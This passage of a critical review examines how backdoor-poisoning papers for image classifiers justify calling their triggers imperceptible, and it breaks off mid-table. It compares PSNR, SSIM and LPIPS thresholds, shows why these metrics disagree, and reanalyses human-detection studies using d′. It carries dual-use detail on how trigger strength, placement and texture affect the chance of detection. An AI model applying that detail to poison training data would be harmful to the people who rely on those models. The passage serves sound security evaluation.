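Lin and colleagues took their PSNR range of 26 to 34 dB from other work on invisible backdoors. They observe that most PSNRs in that work fall within the range, cite three papers as examples, and set their default floor at 30 dB. The range therefore describes what earlier attackers published, and it would reflect whether people can see the triggers only if those attackers had tested that.

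The INACTIVE paper, one of the three examples, gives little support to the lower half of the range. INACTIVE averages a PSNR of 35.9 dB on small pictures and 34.6 dB on ImageNet, and the paper measures ISSBA, the attack from another of the three examples, at 31.3 dB. The paper marks BLTO as not invisible, and BLTO has almost the same PSNR as Lin and colleagues' default.

Lin and colleagues point out that a trigger can seem invisible in a paper merely because the printed picture is small, so they added enlarged versions. They judged the trigger imperceptible in those too, but this is their own opinion of their own pictures. Elsewhere they describe the 28 dB trigger as "minimally visible", which is a weaker claim.

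They also acknowledge that their scores conflict. At floors of 26 and 28 dB, the Univ trigger that they call visibly intrusive scores better than IU on SSIM and LPIPS. IU scores better on all three measures only at floors of 30 dB and above.

Yue and colleagues write that the SSIM limit of 0.9 "indicates a good level of stealthiness", but they give no citation or test to support it. They argue that SSIM follows human perception more closely than PSNR does, which is a reason to use SSIM but doesn't justify the 0.9 limit. The inventors of SSIM set no such threshold either.

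SIG, an older attack that adds a regular wave to the picture, scored 0.8988 in Yue and colleagues' comparison. It would narrowly fail their limit of 0.9, although its PSNR was 1 dB better than that of their own trigger.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* uses an LPIPS cut-off of 0.5, above which people are "generally considered" to notice a change. The paper credits this figure to a 2023 article on R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS designed to resist deliberate manipulation, and does not test it with viewers. LPIPS has no obvious cut-off because its weights reflect people's judgments of which picture looked closer, not whether they noticed a change.

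A cut-off of 0.5 excludes very little. In the paper's measurements on CIFAR-10, a white 3×3 square in the corner, the standard example of a visible trigger, scores 0.018, and a Hello Kitty overlay at 20% strength scores 0.019. Both triggers would still pass with scores more than twenty times higher.

The paper also applies the cut-off unevenly. It calls the alternative triggers imperceptible because their LPIPS stays below 0.29 on every dataset, despite SSIMs between 0.16 and 0.27. Input-Aware triggers also meet the cut-off on CIFAR-10, with an LPIPS of 0.236, but the paper calls them perceptible because their SSIM is below 0.03 and their LPIPS reaches 0.59 on TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel photographs.

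None of these three papers reports a test in which people looked for the trigger. Li and colleagues' cap of 15 steps out of 255 likewise rested on their own judgement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, and Arazzi and Nocera, avoid the problem by setting no cut-off and comparing their scores with those of other triggers or versions. Such comparisons can support a claim that one trigger is closer to the original than another, but both could still be visible.

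### What a stricter limit costs the attacker

Lin and colleagues measured how attack success changes with the minimum allowed PSNR. Their generator uses a graph that links classes with similar features, so that the triggers for related classes reinforce each other. They also ran the attack without the links.

| PSNR floor | Attack success with links | Attack success without links |
|---|---|---|
| 26 dB | 93.1% | 83.9% |
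| 28 dB | 92.0% | 62.6% |
| 30 dB | 91.3% | 15.1% |
| 32 dB | 83.4% | 1.7% |
| 34 dB | 82.0% | 1.1% |

The poisoning rate was apparently 0.62%, or eight pictures per class. The table's caption gives 0.062%, but that would be less than one picture per class.

Going from 26 to 34 dB makes the typical pixel change 2.5 times smaller. With links, the attack's success rate falls by 11 percentage points over this range, mostly between 30 and 32 dB. The default minimum of 30 dB is therefore about as strict as it can be before success drops noticeably. Without links, the attack works at 26 dB and has mostly failed by 30 dB. A researcher with this weaker method could publish a working "imperceptible" attack only if readers accepted 26 dB as imperceptible, which gives researchers a reason to prefer a lenient cut-off.

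Attackers may also accept a worse score so that the trigger survives image processing. Yue and colleagues tried a version of their trigger made of very fine waves. It beat their chosen trigger on all three measures, with a PSNR of 31.2 dB, an SSIM of 0.953 and a success rate of 97.2%. But filtering the pictures cut its success rate to 4.3%, compared with 86.1% for the chosen trigger. Coarser waves still succeeded 84.7% of the time after filtering, but they had to be stronger, which lowered the PSNR to 21.6 dB.

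Strengthening the chosen trigger so that the PSNR fell from 25.0 to 24.1 dB raised success from 87.8% to 95.6%, but strengthening it further, to 23.2 dB, lowered success to 91.6%.

The LPIPS penalty in Arazzi and Nocera's attack moderately reduced the attack's success rate on three of their four datasets. On CIFAR-10, it lowered LPIPS from 0.135 to 0.031 and the success rate from 91.1% to 84.4%. Starting from the picture's own pixels instead of random noise lowered LPIPS slightly further, to 0.029, and the success rate to 82.2%.

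The exception was SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where the penalty and the new starting point together cut LPIPS from 0.290 to 0.092 and the attack's success rate rose from 72.1% to 76.7%. Arazzi and Nocera suggest that a trigger very unlike the rest of the picture can shift the classifier's attention to neighbouring digits, which belong to other classes, so a fainter trigger can sometimes work better.

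### The same attack with different scores

A cut-off is also hard to apply when papers report different scores for the same attack, as they do for WaNet, which slightly warps the image.

| Source | Pictures | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Removing the Trigger* | CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.007 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | STL-10, GTSRB and SVHN, averaged | 0.770 | 0.074 |
| Gong and colleagues (DBAVT, a variant of WaNet) | CIFAR-10, enlarged for the classifier | 0.991 | 0.046 |

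If the minimum SSIM were 0.9, the warp would pass in two papers and fail in the third. The LPIPS values differ by a factor of ten.

The choice of pictures explains part of the gap between the first two rows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues label their table as CIFAR-10, but according to their text the scores are averages over three other datasets: general photographs (STL-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN). A warp moves pixels, which changes a picture a lot at edges but hardly at all in flat areas, so its score depends on what the picture shows.

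However, content probably does not explain the whole gap. In *Removing the Trigger*, the same warp scored an SSIM of 0.950 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, and 0.935 on TinyImageNet. That difference of 0.015 is much smaller than the 0.17 gap between the two papers.

The strength of the warp may also differ. *Removing the Trigger* used a four-by-four grid and a strength of 0.5, but the main text of the INACTIVE paper doesn't give its settings. The INACTIVE paper reports a PSNR of 14.2 dB for WaNet, which corresponds to a typical change of about 50 steps out of 255. That is a large change for a gentle warp, which suggests that the paper either used a much stronger warp or calculated the score differently.

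Gong and colleagues' figure comes from a variant of WaNet made for vision transformers, a type of network that divides a picture into patches. Their network needs pictures of 224×224 pixels, so they enlarged each CIFAR-10 picture sevenfold in width and height. They do not report whether they computed SSIM before or after enlarging. If they did so after, the standard 11-pixel window would span less than two original pixels, and the smooth enlargement could well have raised the score.

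Scores for the Blend overlay also differ between papers. On CIFAR-10, its SSIM is 0.495 in *Removing the Trigger* and 0.792 in Yue and colleagues' comparison. The first paper used a Hello Kitty image at 20% strength, while the second doesn't specify the overlay image or its strength, so the triggers may have been different.

That explanation works less well for LPIPS. *Removing the Trigger* reports 0.019 for Blend, while Tajalli and colleagues measured 0.048. Both used the AlexNet version of LPIPS on CIFAR-10, and Tajalli and colleagues' largest measured pixel change, 0.191, also fits an overlay of about 20%. The gap could still come from a different overlay picture, or from a different input size or pixel range for AlexNet.

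## Why do the metrics disagree about the same trigger?

Papers report conflicting scores partly because they use different settings and software. But the metrics also disagree when one team computes all of them on the same images, because each formula weights a trigger's size, strength and position differently.

### Ten attacks and ten metrics

In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues published scores for ten attacks on four datasets. The images are 32×32 pixels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 64×64 in Tiny-ImageNet, and 80×80 in Imagenette, which the researchers shrank from larger photographs. They compared clean images with triggered ones using ten metrics: L1, L2, L∞, MSE, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, pHash, IS and SAM. The pHash metric compares short fingerprints of the two images, IS uses a pretrained classifier to detect a change in meaning, and SAM measures shifts in the mix of red, green and blue.

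They then checked whether the metrics rank the attacks in the same order. Within a dataset, the average rank correlation between two image metrics was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. L2, MSE and PSNR carry nearly the same information, but removing the three pairs they form, out of 45 in total, would only lower the average to about 0.67.

The estimate is less certain than the size of the study suggests. Tajalli and colleagues had 76 results, but many come from the same attack at two poisoning rates, which do not change how a triggered image looks. When they pooled the datasets, the average was 0.66. Resampling whole attacks gave a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.80. (The study also measured traces of the backdoor inside the model, and those mostly ranked the attacks differently from the image metrics.)

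L∞ disagreed most with the other metrics. The table shows why, with eight of the Imagenette triggers as examples. Adap-Patch and Narcissus use a weaker trigger in training than in testing, and the table gives the testing one.

| Trigger | L1 | L∞ | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 73.3 | 0.879 | 26.0 | 0.981 | 0.0152 |
| BppAttack (reduced colour depth) | 151 | 0.020 | 40.6 | 0.983 | 0.0019 |
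| WaNet (warp) | 225 | 0.190 | 33.3 | 0.981 | 0.0140 |
| Adap-Patch (patches) | 424 | 0.960 | 18.4 | 0.955 | 0.0540 |
| Grond (computed pattern) | 476 | 0.035 | 31.6 | 0.882 | 0.0482 |
| Blend (overlay) | 1,620 | 0.198 | 20.0 | 0.697 | 0.203 |
| DFST (style filter) | 3,220 | 0.532 | 13.5 | 0.692 | 0.335 |
| Narcissus (computed pattern) | 3,310 | 0.188 | 15.0 | 0.615 | 0.428 |

The BadNets patch has the lowest L1 in the table and the second-highest L∞. Narcissus has the highest L1 and the third-lowest L∞, because it changes the whole picture but no single value by much. Across these eight triggers, the rank correlation is −0.07 between L1 and L∞ and 0.97 between SSIM and LPIPS.

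Even SSIM and LPIPS can be nearly the same for two very different triggers. The opaque BadNets patch and the WaNet warp have the same SSIM and almost equal LPIPS. However, PSNR is 7.3 dB better for the warp, while L1 is three times lower for the patch. A researcher could therefore cite a standard metric to support a claim that either trigger is less noticeable than the other.

Which attack scores best on Imagenette also depends on the metric. BppAttack has the best L2, L∞, MSE, PSNR and LPIPS scores. DFBA, which uses a small, high-contrast patch, has the best L1, pHash, IS and SAM scores. BppAttack does relatively badly on SAM (0.029, compared with 0.0014 for BadNets), probably because it rounds each colour separately, which slightly shifts the colour mix across the whole picture.

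Tajalli and colleagues also combined the metrics by converting each score to a percentile within its dataset, with 0 for the smallest change, and averaging the percentiles. BppAttack had the lowest average at 0.15, followed by DFBA at 0.27, WaNet at 0.31 and BadNets at 0.37. But this average includes squared error three times, as L2, MSE and PSNR, and a different selection of metrics could change the order of attacks with averages this close.

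### A small patch gets lost in the average

SSIM averages similarity over many windows, so a trigger that heavily distorts a few windows can get the same score as one that slightly distorts all of them. This is probably why the patch and the warp both score 0.981.

In the original version of SSIM, a 3×3 patch in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture touches only nine of the 484 windows. If all nine scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the average would still be 475/484, or 0.981. For a patch in the centre, which touches 169 windows, the average would be 0.651.

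Other versions of SSIM give other limits. *Image Thresholding* (2026), for example, uses scikit-image's default 7×7 window. Some programs add a border around the picture so that they can centre a window on every pixel. ClearView, a commercial program, fills this border with zeros, according to Venkataramanan and colleagues.

| Version of SSIM | Windows in a 32×32 picture | Touched by a corner patch | Average if those score zero | Touched by a central patch | Average if those score zero |
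|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11×11 windows, no border | 484 | 9 | 0.981 | 169 | 0.651 |
| 7×7 windows, no border | 676 | 9 | 0.987 | 81 | 0.880 |
| 11×11 windows, added border | 1,024 | 64 | 0.938 | 169 | 0.835 |

Adding a border makes the corner patch count for more and the central patch for less.

Tajalli and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.956 for BadNets on CIFAR-10. If they used the original version of SSIM, their patch must have touched more than nine windows, because even nine scores of −1, the lowest possible, would only lower the average to 0.963. The patch may have been slightly away from the edge or larger than 3×3, or their software may have added a border.

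Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*. To compare with their own trigger, which they had designed to be imperceptible, they put a plainly visible white square of 21×21 pixels in the top right corner of every video frame, covering about 0.9% of the frame. They computed SSIM separately in regions of 28×28 pixels. The white square averaged 0.987, higher than both their own trigger (0.983) and WaNet (0.933).

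Their figures match a frame divided into 64 regions with the square inside only one. That region had an SSIM of 0.173, and averaging it with 63 perfect scores gives the reported 0.987. The average PSNR of 97 dB is even less informative. Identical regions have an infinite PSNR, so the researchers' software must have replaced infinity with a large number, apparently about 98 dB, in 63 of the 64 regions. The researchers recognised that the untouched area dominated both averages, and they also reported the worst region's score.

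PSNR and LPIPS also average over the whole picture, so they dilute a small patch too.

A patch can still get bad scores if it is large or badly placed. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* reports that BadNets has high LPIPS, low PSNR and low SSIM, which seems to contradict Tajalli and colleagues' results. Both sets of measurements could be right, because "BadNets" refers to a type of attack and does not specify the size, colour or position of the patch.

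### Slightly moved pixels count as large errors

If a trigger moves part of the picture, a full-reference metric compares pixels that no longer belong together.

A picture of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternating between black and white, looks the same after the stripes move one pixel to the right. But every black pixel is now white and every white pixel is black, so the MSE is 1, its maximum, and the PSNR is 0 dB, the same as for an all-black picture compared with an all-white one. SSIM is close to −1 because light and dark have swapped places in every window. If the stripes move one more pixel, they line up with the original again, and the PSNR is infinite unless the edge has changed.

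Ordinary photographs are less regular, but their edges cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) points out that a slightly rotated or shifted picture usually looks similar to a person yet can be far from the original in Lp distance. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that removing a few important edges can greatly change what people see even though the Lp distance is small.

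In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) measured how much small shifts change the metrics' scores. They first confirmed that such shifts are hard to see. People who compared 256×256-pixel photographs side by side called them the same in 80.7% of trials when one was shifted by one pixel, and in 93.3% when neither was shifted.

The researchers then took the image patches used to develop LPIPS, where each original comes with two distorted versions. For each metric, they calculated which version was closer to the original, moved both versions sideways by the same amount, and repeated the calculation. This equal shift should rarely have changed which version was closer. The table shows how often it did for each metric.

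| Metric | 64×64 pixels, moved by 1 | 64×64 pixels, moved by 3 | 256×256 pixels, moved by 1 | 256×256 pixels, moved by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 12.3% | 28.8% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| SSIM | 13.1% | 32.7% | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 6.8% | 9.7% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

LPIPS was the most stable of the three metrics, but its results still changed sometimes. The results of all three metrics changed much more often on the smaller pictures, where one pixel is a larger part of the width. Backdoor researchers often use even smaller pictures, such as the 32×32 ones in CIFAR-10.

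*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports a similar test on 64×64-pixel patches that people had judged to be the same as the original or different from it. A one-pixel shift reduced agreement between these judgements and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales, by almost 12 points. A two-pixel shift reduced it by 18 points, compared with about 7 for LPIPS without fitted weights and 3 with them. The researchers assumed that people's answers would stay the same after the shift. That is reasonable for one pixel but doubtful for two, since viewers in Ghildyal and Liu's study noticed a two-pixel shift in larger pictures 44% of the time. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a visible change.

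WaNet exploits this gap between pixel positions and appearance. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), its trigger is hard to see because people are bad at noticing smooth geometric distortions. Yet its largest pixel change on Imagenette is 0.190, about 48 steps out of 255, which is almost the same as the Blend overlay's.

One remedy is to line up the two pictures before comparing them. PASS, the score that Li and colleagues used in 2019, does this with a homography, a single transformation of the whole picture that can undo a shift, a rotation or a change of viewpoint. A homography cannot undo WaNet's warp, because the warp moves different parts of the picture in different directions.

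### Texture hides changes that a smooth area reveals

The same change can be obvious in a clear sky and hard to find in grass. Vision researchers call this texture masking. *GreedyFool* (2020) illustrates it with a 3×3 block of pixels changed by 100 on a 0–255 scale. The block is easy to see in a smooth part of the picture and difficult to recognise in a textured part. The researchers judged this themselves from one picture and did not test it with viewers.

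PSNR does not depend on where the block is. If the block changes by 100 steps in all three colours, a 224×224-pixel picture has a PSNR of 45.6 dB, almost 10 dB better than the 35.9 dB of INACTIVE, which describes its trigger as imperceptible. SSIM hardly helps in a picture this large, because the block touches at most 169 of the 45,796 windows. The average cannot fall below about 0.996 unless some windows have negative scores.

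Within a single window, however, SSIM does allow for texture. Venkataramanan and colleagues show this by rewriting its contrast ratio in terms of the relative change in contrast, Σ:

c = (2(1 + Σ) + C₂/σ₁²) / (1 + (1 + Σ)² + C₂/σ₁²)

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the original window and C₂ is the constant 0.0009. Suppose a trigger raises the standard deviation by 0.02. In a nearly smooth window, a rise from 0.02 to 0.04 is a 100% change, and the contrast ratio drops to 0.86. In a busy window, a rise from 0.20 to 0.22 is a 10% change, and the ratio stays above 0.99.

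PSNR and SSIM can rank two triggers differently just because one trigger changes smooth areas and the other changes textured ones. A warp mostly changes edges and texture, while added noise changes smooth areas too. GreedyFool measures texture by the standard deviation of each pixel and its eight neighbours, and uses this to put changes where people are less likely to see them.

Attackers can also adjust a trigger to each picture. The trigger in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) takes on some of the surrounding colour, and its texture is fainter in smooth pictures than in complex ones. An average score for such an attack combines triggers of different strengths.

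The metrics also differ in how they treat new detail. This may be why Lin and colleagues' IU trigger, at its lowest PSNR floors, scored better than the older Univ overlay on PSNR but worse on SSIM and LPIPS. The overlay may change pixel values a lot but keep most of the picture's local pattern, while IU may make smaller changes that disturb the pattern more.

### The ranking changes with the dataset

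How the patch compares with the warp depends on the dataset. Tajalli and colleagues' results for four triggers show how much the scores vary.

| Trigger | PSNR, CIFAR-10 | PSNR, Tiny-ImageNet | PSNR, Imagenette | LPIPS, CIFAR-10 | LPIPS, Tiny-ImageNet | LPIPS, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.8 dB | 26.5 dB | 26.0 dB | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.015 |
| WaNet | 31.5 dB | 26.6 dB | 33.3 dB | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
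| Blend | 21.0 dB | 20.9 dB | 20.0 dB | 0.048 | 0.11 | 0.203 |
| DFBA | 25.3 dB | 31.3 dB | 33.1 dB | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the warp has a much better PSNR than the BadNets patch. On Tiny-ImageNet, their PSNRs are nearly equal, and the patch has the better SSIM (0.96 versus 0.93). The two triggers have nearly the same LPIPS on all three datasets, but both values are about ten times higher on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

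The PSNR of DFBA's fixed-size patch improves as the pictures get larger, but the PSNR of BadNets hardly changes because its patch grows with the picture. The L1 of BadNets rises from 13.2 on CIFAR-10 to 73.3 on Imagenette, roughly in proportion to the number of pixels.

For Blend, LPIPS is more than four times higher on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, while PSNR drops by only 1 dB. The gap is even larger for BppAttack, whose LPIPS rises from 0.0002 on CIFAR-100 to 0.0019 on Imagenette while its PSNR stays between 40 and 41 dB. Larger pictures give AlexNet more positions at which to detect a pattern, which may explain part of the increase. An LPIPS cut-off chosen on small pictures therefore cannot simply be reused on larger ones.

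Besides picture size, the datasets differ in their subjects and amount of detail, which matters especially for a warp. Attack settings can also vary. The largest change that the Narcissus trigger makes during testing is 0.59 on Tiny-ImageNet but 0.188 on the other three datasets, which suggests that the researchers used a stronger version on Tiny-ImageNet. Its PSNR there is only 10.4 dB, compared with about 15 dB on the others.

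### Training triggers and test triggers

An attacker who trains with a faint trigger and later uses a bolder one produces two sets of scores.

Turner and colleagues did this in 2019 with a small black-and-white pattern. They trained networks on versions that changed pixel values by 16, 32 or 64 steps out of 255, and also tested them with the full-strength pattern. Going from 16 steps to 255 makes each change up to 16 times larger, which can lower PSNR by as much as 24 dB. In another version, they put the pattern in all four corners so it would survive when the training software flipped or cropped the picture. If the four copies change the picture equally, this lowers PSNR by another 6 dB compared with one corner.

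Tajalli and colleagues measured both versions of the trigger for three attacks. These are their results on Imagenette.

| Attack | PSNR, training | PSNR, test | SSIM, training | SSIM, test | LPIPS, training | LPIPS, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 24.2 dB | 15.0 dB | 0.861 | 0.615 | 0.113 | 0.428 |
| Adap-Patch | 28.2 dB | 18.4 dB | 0.967 | 0.955 | 0.023 | 0.054 |
| Adap-Blend | 25.4 dB | 19.9 dB | 0.865 | 0.697 | 0.077 | 0.203 |

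The largest change in the Narcissus trigger is three times as large in testing as in training. Tripling every change would lower PSNR by 9.5 dB, close to the measured drop of 9.2 dB.

Adap-Patch lowers PSNR slightly more than Narcissus does, but it barely changes SSIM. SSIM averages scores over small windows of the image, and the patches probably affect only a small share of them. Once a window has a low score, making the patch bolder cannot lower the average much further.

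Which version of a trigger is measured can reverse a comparison between attacks. On Imagenette, Blend has a PSNR of 20.0 dB, an SSIM of 0.697 and an LPIPS of 0.203. On all three metrics, the training version of Narcissus scores better than Blend and the test version scores worse.

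## What do people notice when they are shown triggered images?

Most human studies of backdoor triggers copy a test that Nguyen and Tran ran in 2021 for WaNet, their attack that slightly warps the whole picture. They drew 25 pictures at random from GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They taught 40 people how the attack works and what traces it leaves, then asked each person whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers.

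They did the same for four older triggers: an opaque patch, the Blend overlay, the wavy stripes of SIG, and ReFool, which adds a fake reflection. Each trigger's fooling rate is the share of answers that were wrong. Half of the pictures were triggered, so pure guessing would give 50%.

| Trigger | Fooling rate, triggered pictures | Fooling rate, clean pictures | Fooling rate, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
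| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| ReFool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

People made far more mistakes with WaNet than with any of the older triggers. Nguyen and Tran concluded that even trained people find the warp hard to detect, and added that the 38.6% error rate is not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

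People's error rate on the same 25 clean signs ranged from 2.6% to 17.4%, depending on which trigger they were looking for. People looking for stripes mistook almost none of the clean signs for triggered ones, while people looking for a slight bend mistook about one in six.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

The fooling rate on triggered pictures is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how readily people call a picture triggered. Someone who calls every picture clean has a fooling rate of 100% on triggered pictures, even if the trigger is a bright yellow square.

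Signal detection theory, a method from experimental psychology, separates what people can see from how readily they say so. It uses two rates. A hit is a triggered picture that someone correctly calls triggered, and a false alarm is a clean picture that someone wrongly calls triggered. The measure d′ ("d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The theory assumes that each picture looks more or less suspicious to a viewer, and that these impressions form one bell curve for clean pictures and another of the same width for triggered ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. If d′ is 0, viewers cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart. A wary viewer and a trusting viewer who can tell them apart equally well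 will have different hit rates but the same d′.

For WaNet, the hit rate is 100% − 38.6% = 61.4%, and the false-alarm rate is 17.4%:

d′ = z(0.614) − z(0.174) = 0.29 − (−0.94) = 1.23

A viewer with a d′ of 1.23 who was shown one warped sign and one clean sign would find the warped one more suspicious about 81% of the time. The true figure for a typical participant may be slightly higher, because pooling answers from wary and trusting people tends to lower d′.

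People called warped signs triggered 3.5 times as often as clean signs. The rates would have been equal if people could not perceive the warp, so "imperceptible" does not fit this result. The result does fit the weaker claim that the warp is much harder to notice than the four older triggers, which have d′ values between 2.9 and 3.9.

Nguyen and Tran judged by eye, from one example picture, that the warp is almost invisible at the strength they used. Their participants noticed it more often than that judgment suggests, and the paper shows the two warped signs that participants detected most often. One sign should be round but is not entirely so, and the other has a slightly curved right edge. Real signs can also be bent, but few in this dataset are.

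A warp may be unusually easy to notice on a traffic sign, since people know that a stop sign has straight edges. A slight change in the shape of a dog or cloud is harder to spot.

### Repeating the test with new triggers

Two later teams used the same design to show that their triggers were harder to see than WaNet's. Wang, Zhai and Ma did so in 2022 for BppAttack, which reduces colour depth. They also used 25 traffic signs, triggered copies of those signs and 40 trained participants, and they retested all five earlier triggers.

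The fooling rate for BppAttack was 50.7% on triggered signs and 48.1% on clean ones, which gives a d′ of 0.03. These participants performed as if they were guessing. For WaNet, they had a fooling rate of 42.0% on triggered signs and 21.8% on clean ones, or a d′ of 0.98. (The paper prints an overall rate of 30.9%, but the average of the two figures is 31.9%, so one of the three is probably a misprint. Correcting it could raise d′ to about 1.05.)

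In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) tested a trigger that a neural network generates for each picture. They capped the change to any pixel value at 0.005, which is little more than one step out of 255 if values run from 0 to 1. In the paper's example pictures, they had to amplify the change 500 times to make it visible.

Participants called 39.2% of signs with LIRA's trigger and 40.0% of clean signs triggered, which gives a d′ of −0.02, or effectively zero. LIRA's fooling rate on triggered signs was 60.8%, the highest of any trigger in these yes-or-no tests, but it exceeded 50% only because these participants tended to answer "clean". The higher rate therefore does not mean that LIRA's trigger is harder to see than BppAttack's.

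*LIRA* compares this result with fooling rates for the patch, Blend, ReFool and WaNet. These figures all match Nguyen and Tran's to the decimal, so the researchers apparently copied them and tested only LIRA on people. The comparison is therefore between two groups of participants, who may have differed in eyesight, effort or the screens they used.

In a third study, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared their own attack with WaNet and BppAttack. Their 40 participants received instructions about each attack and judged 10 triggered and 10 clean pictures for each, giving 800 answers per attack. The table shows d′ for every trigger in these studies, calculated from the published error rates.

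| Trigger | Nguyen and Tran | *LIRA* | Wang, Zhai and Ma | Wang, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.91 | – | 3.29 | – |
| Blend | 3.47 | – | 3.46 | 4.15 |
| SIG | 3.87 | – | 4.03 | 4.55 |
| ReFool | 3.12 | – | 2.68 | – |
| WaNet | 1.23 | – | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| SSBA | – | – | – | 0.81 |
| BppAttack | – | – | 0.03 | 1.64 |
| LIRA | – | −0.02 | – | – |
| Natural object | – | – | – | −0.06 |

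SSBA is another name for ISSBA, which hides a different trigger in each picture. The values above 2.5 are imprecise because they are calculated from only a handful of mistakes, but they clearly show that trained people can see those triggers.

The results for WaNet agree fairly well, with three groups of participants all detecting the warp well above chance. The later teams had an incentive to make WaNet look bad, but the highest d′ comes from its inventors, who had the opposite incentive.

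Two tests of BppAttack gave conflicting results. In its inventors' test, participants could not distinguish its pictures from clean ones. In the later test, participants caught 86.2% of its pictures but also wrongly flagged 29.0% of clean ones, and they found BppAttack easier to detect than WaNet.

Several differences could explain this. The later study apparently used photographs of dogs at 224×224 pixels instead of traffic signs. Rounded colours may be easier to see on large, smooth areas of fur or background than on a small, grainy traffic sign. Wang, Chen and colleagues also took their rival attacks from BackdoorBench, a shared library of attack software whose settings may differ from those of the original paper. Whatever the reason, the original result does not show that BppAttack is invisible in general.

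### A visible object that looks real

Wang, Chen and colleagues use computer-generated objects as triggers. They mixed 10 pictures with a generated dog harness and 10 ordinary photographs of dogs wearing real harnesses, then asked people which were poisoned. Asking whether a picture contains a trigger object would be pointless because the objects are plainly visible.

The fooling rate was 58.5% on generated harnesses and 44.0% on real ones, which gives a d′ of −0.06 and means people could not tell the two apart. Presumably everyone could see the harnesses, so this is evidence that the trigger looks natural, not that it is invisible.

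For the rival attacks, participants compared altered pictures with ordinary ones. The average fooling rates of 51.3% for the harness and 35.4% for WaNet therefore measure different things, although the paper lists them in one table. If the clean pictures in the harness test had shown dogs without harnesses, anyone told to look for a harness would have got every answer right.

The test also covers only one object, in a setting where it belongs. The researchers' software rejects pictures in which the object is missing or clashes with its surroundings, so the worst edits never reach the poisoned dataset. The researchers acknowledge that some objects suit only some classes. For example, a red flower looks ordinary beside a dog but can look unrealistic on a vehicle.

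### Picking the triggered picture from a group

In *MEGATRON*, which describes a clean-label attack on vision transformers, Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave viewers more help by showing them each poisoned picture beside its original. They recruited 50 students and faculty members aged 20 to 30, explained the attack to them, and selected 80 poisoned pictures at random from four datasets.

In the first of two tests, participants saw the original picture, always on the left, beside the poisoned one and rated how similar they were from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("look exactly the same"). More than half of the poisoned pictures averaged above 4.9. If all 50 people rated each picture, at most four of them gave any of these pictures less than a 5.

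A high rating does not show that people saw no difference, because someone who notices a faint speck may still choose 5. The study also had no pairs of identical pictures, so we can't know how often people would rate a perfect copy below 5.

In the second, more informative test, the researchers shuffled the two pictures in each pair and asked which was malicious. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For about half of the poisoned pictures, fewer than 48% of the answers were correct. People therefore did about as well as chance on the typical picture even with the original beside it, which is stronger evidence than a similar result for pictures shown alone.

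However, Gong and colleagues report the results only as a graph of how the pictures were distributed and describe the lower half in words. Some pictures can be easy to identify even when the median is at chance. With 50 answers per picture, guessing would put about 95% of pictures between 36% and 64% correct, so many pictures above that range would be a sign of visible traces.

The volunteers judged only poisoned training pictures. Megatron makes these by slightly changing pictures of the target class, with a limit on how much any pixel can change. Once the model is in use, the attacker instead puts the trigger itself on a picture from another class. The study did not test whether a guard would notice the trigger there.

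Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, used groups of five pictures. Their attack, InvLBA, targets people who enlarge a small training set with AI-generated pictures. It alters the compact internal representation that the image generator, Stable Diffusion, turns into a picture, so the trigger is generated with the picture rather than added afterward.

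The researchers told 20 people about the typical characteristics of backdoor triggers and showed them 200 groups of five pictures from each of three datasets. Only one picture in each group was poisoned, and participants had to find it. A random guess is right one time in five, so guessing gives a fooling rate of 80%.

| Dataset | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-S (small photographs) | 80.78% |
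| ImageNet-10-S (larger photographs) | 80.43% |
| Cars | 79.45% |

All three rates are within a percentage point of chance. The exact percentages could not come from only 200 answers per dataset, but they are consistent with 4,000, so each of the 20 people apparently judged all 200 groups. The paper also prints five of the groups for readers to try themselves, with the answers in an appendix.

### Why fooling rates from different tasks are not comparable

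Fooling rates of 50% and 80% can both mean that people were guessing, depending on how many choices they had, even though 80% looks much better for the attacker. Subtracting the chance level does not make the two rates comparable, because the number of choices also affects how often people who can see something answer correctly.

The table shows the fooling rate that equally able viewers would produce in three tasks, assuming they favor neither answer and their impressions of different pictures are independent.

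| d′ | Judging one picture at a time | Picking from two pictures | Picking from five pictures |
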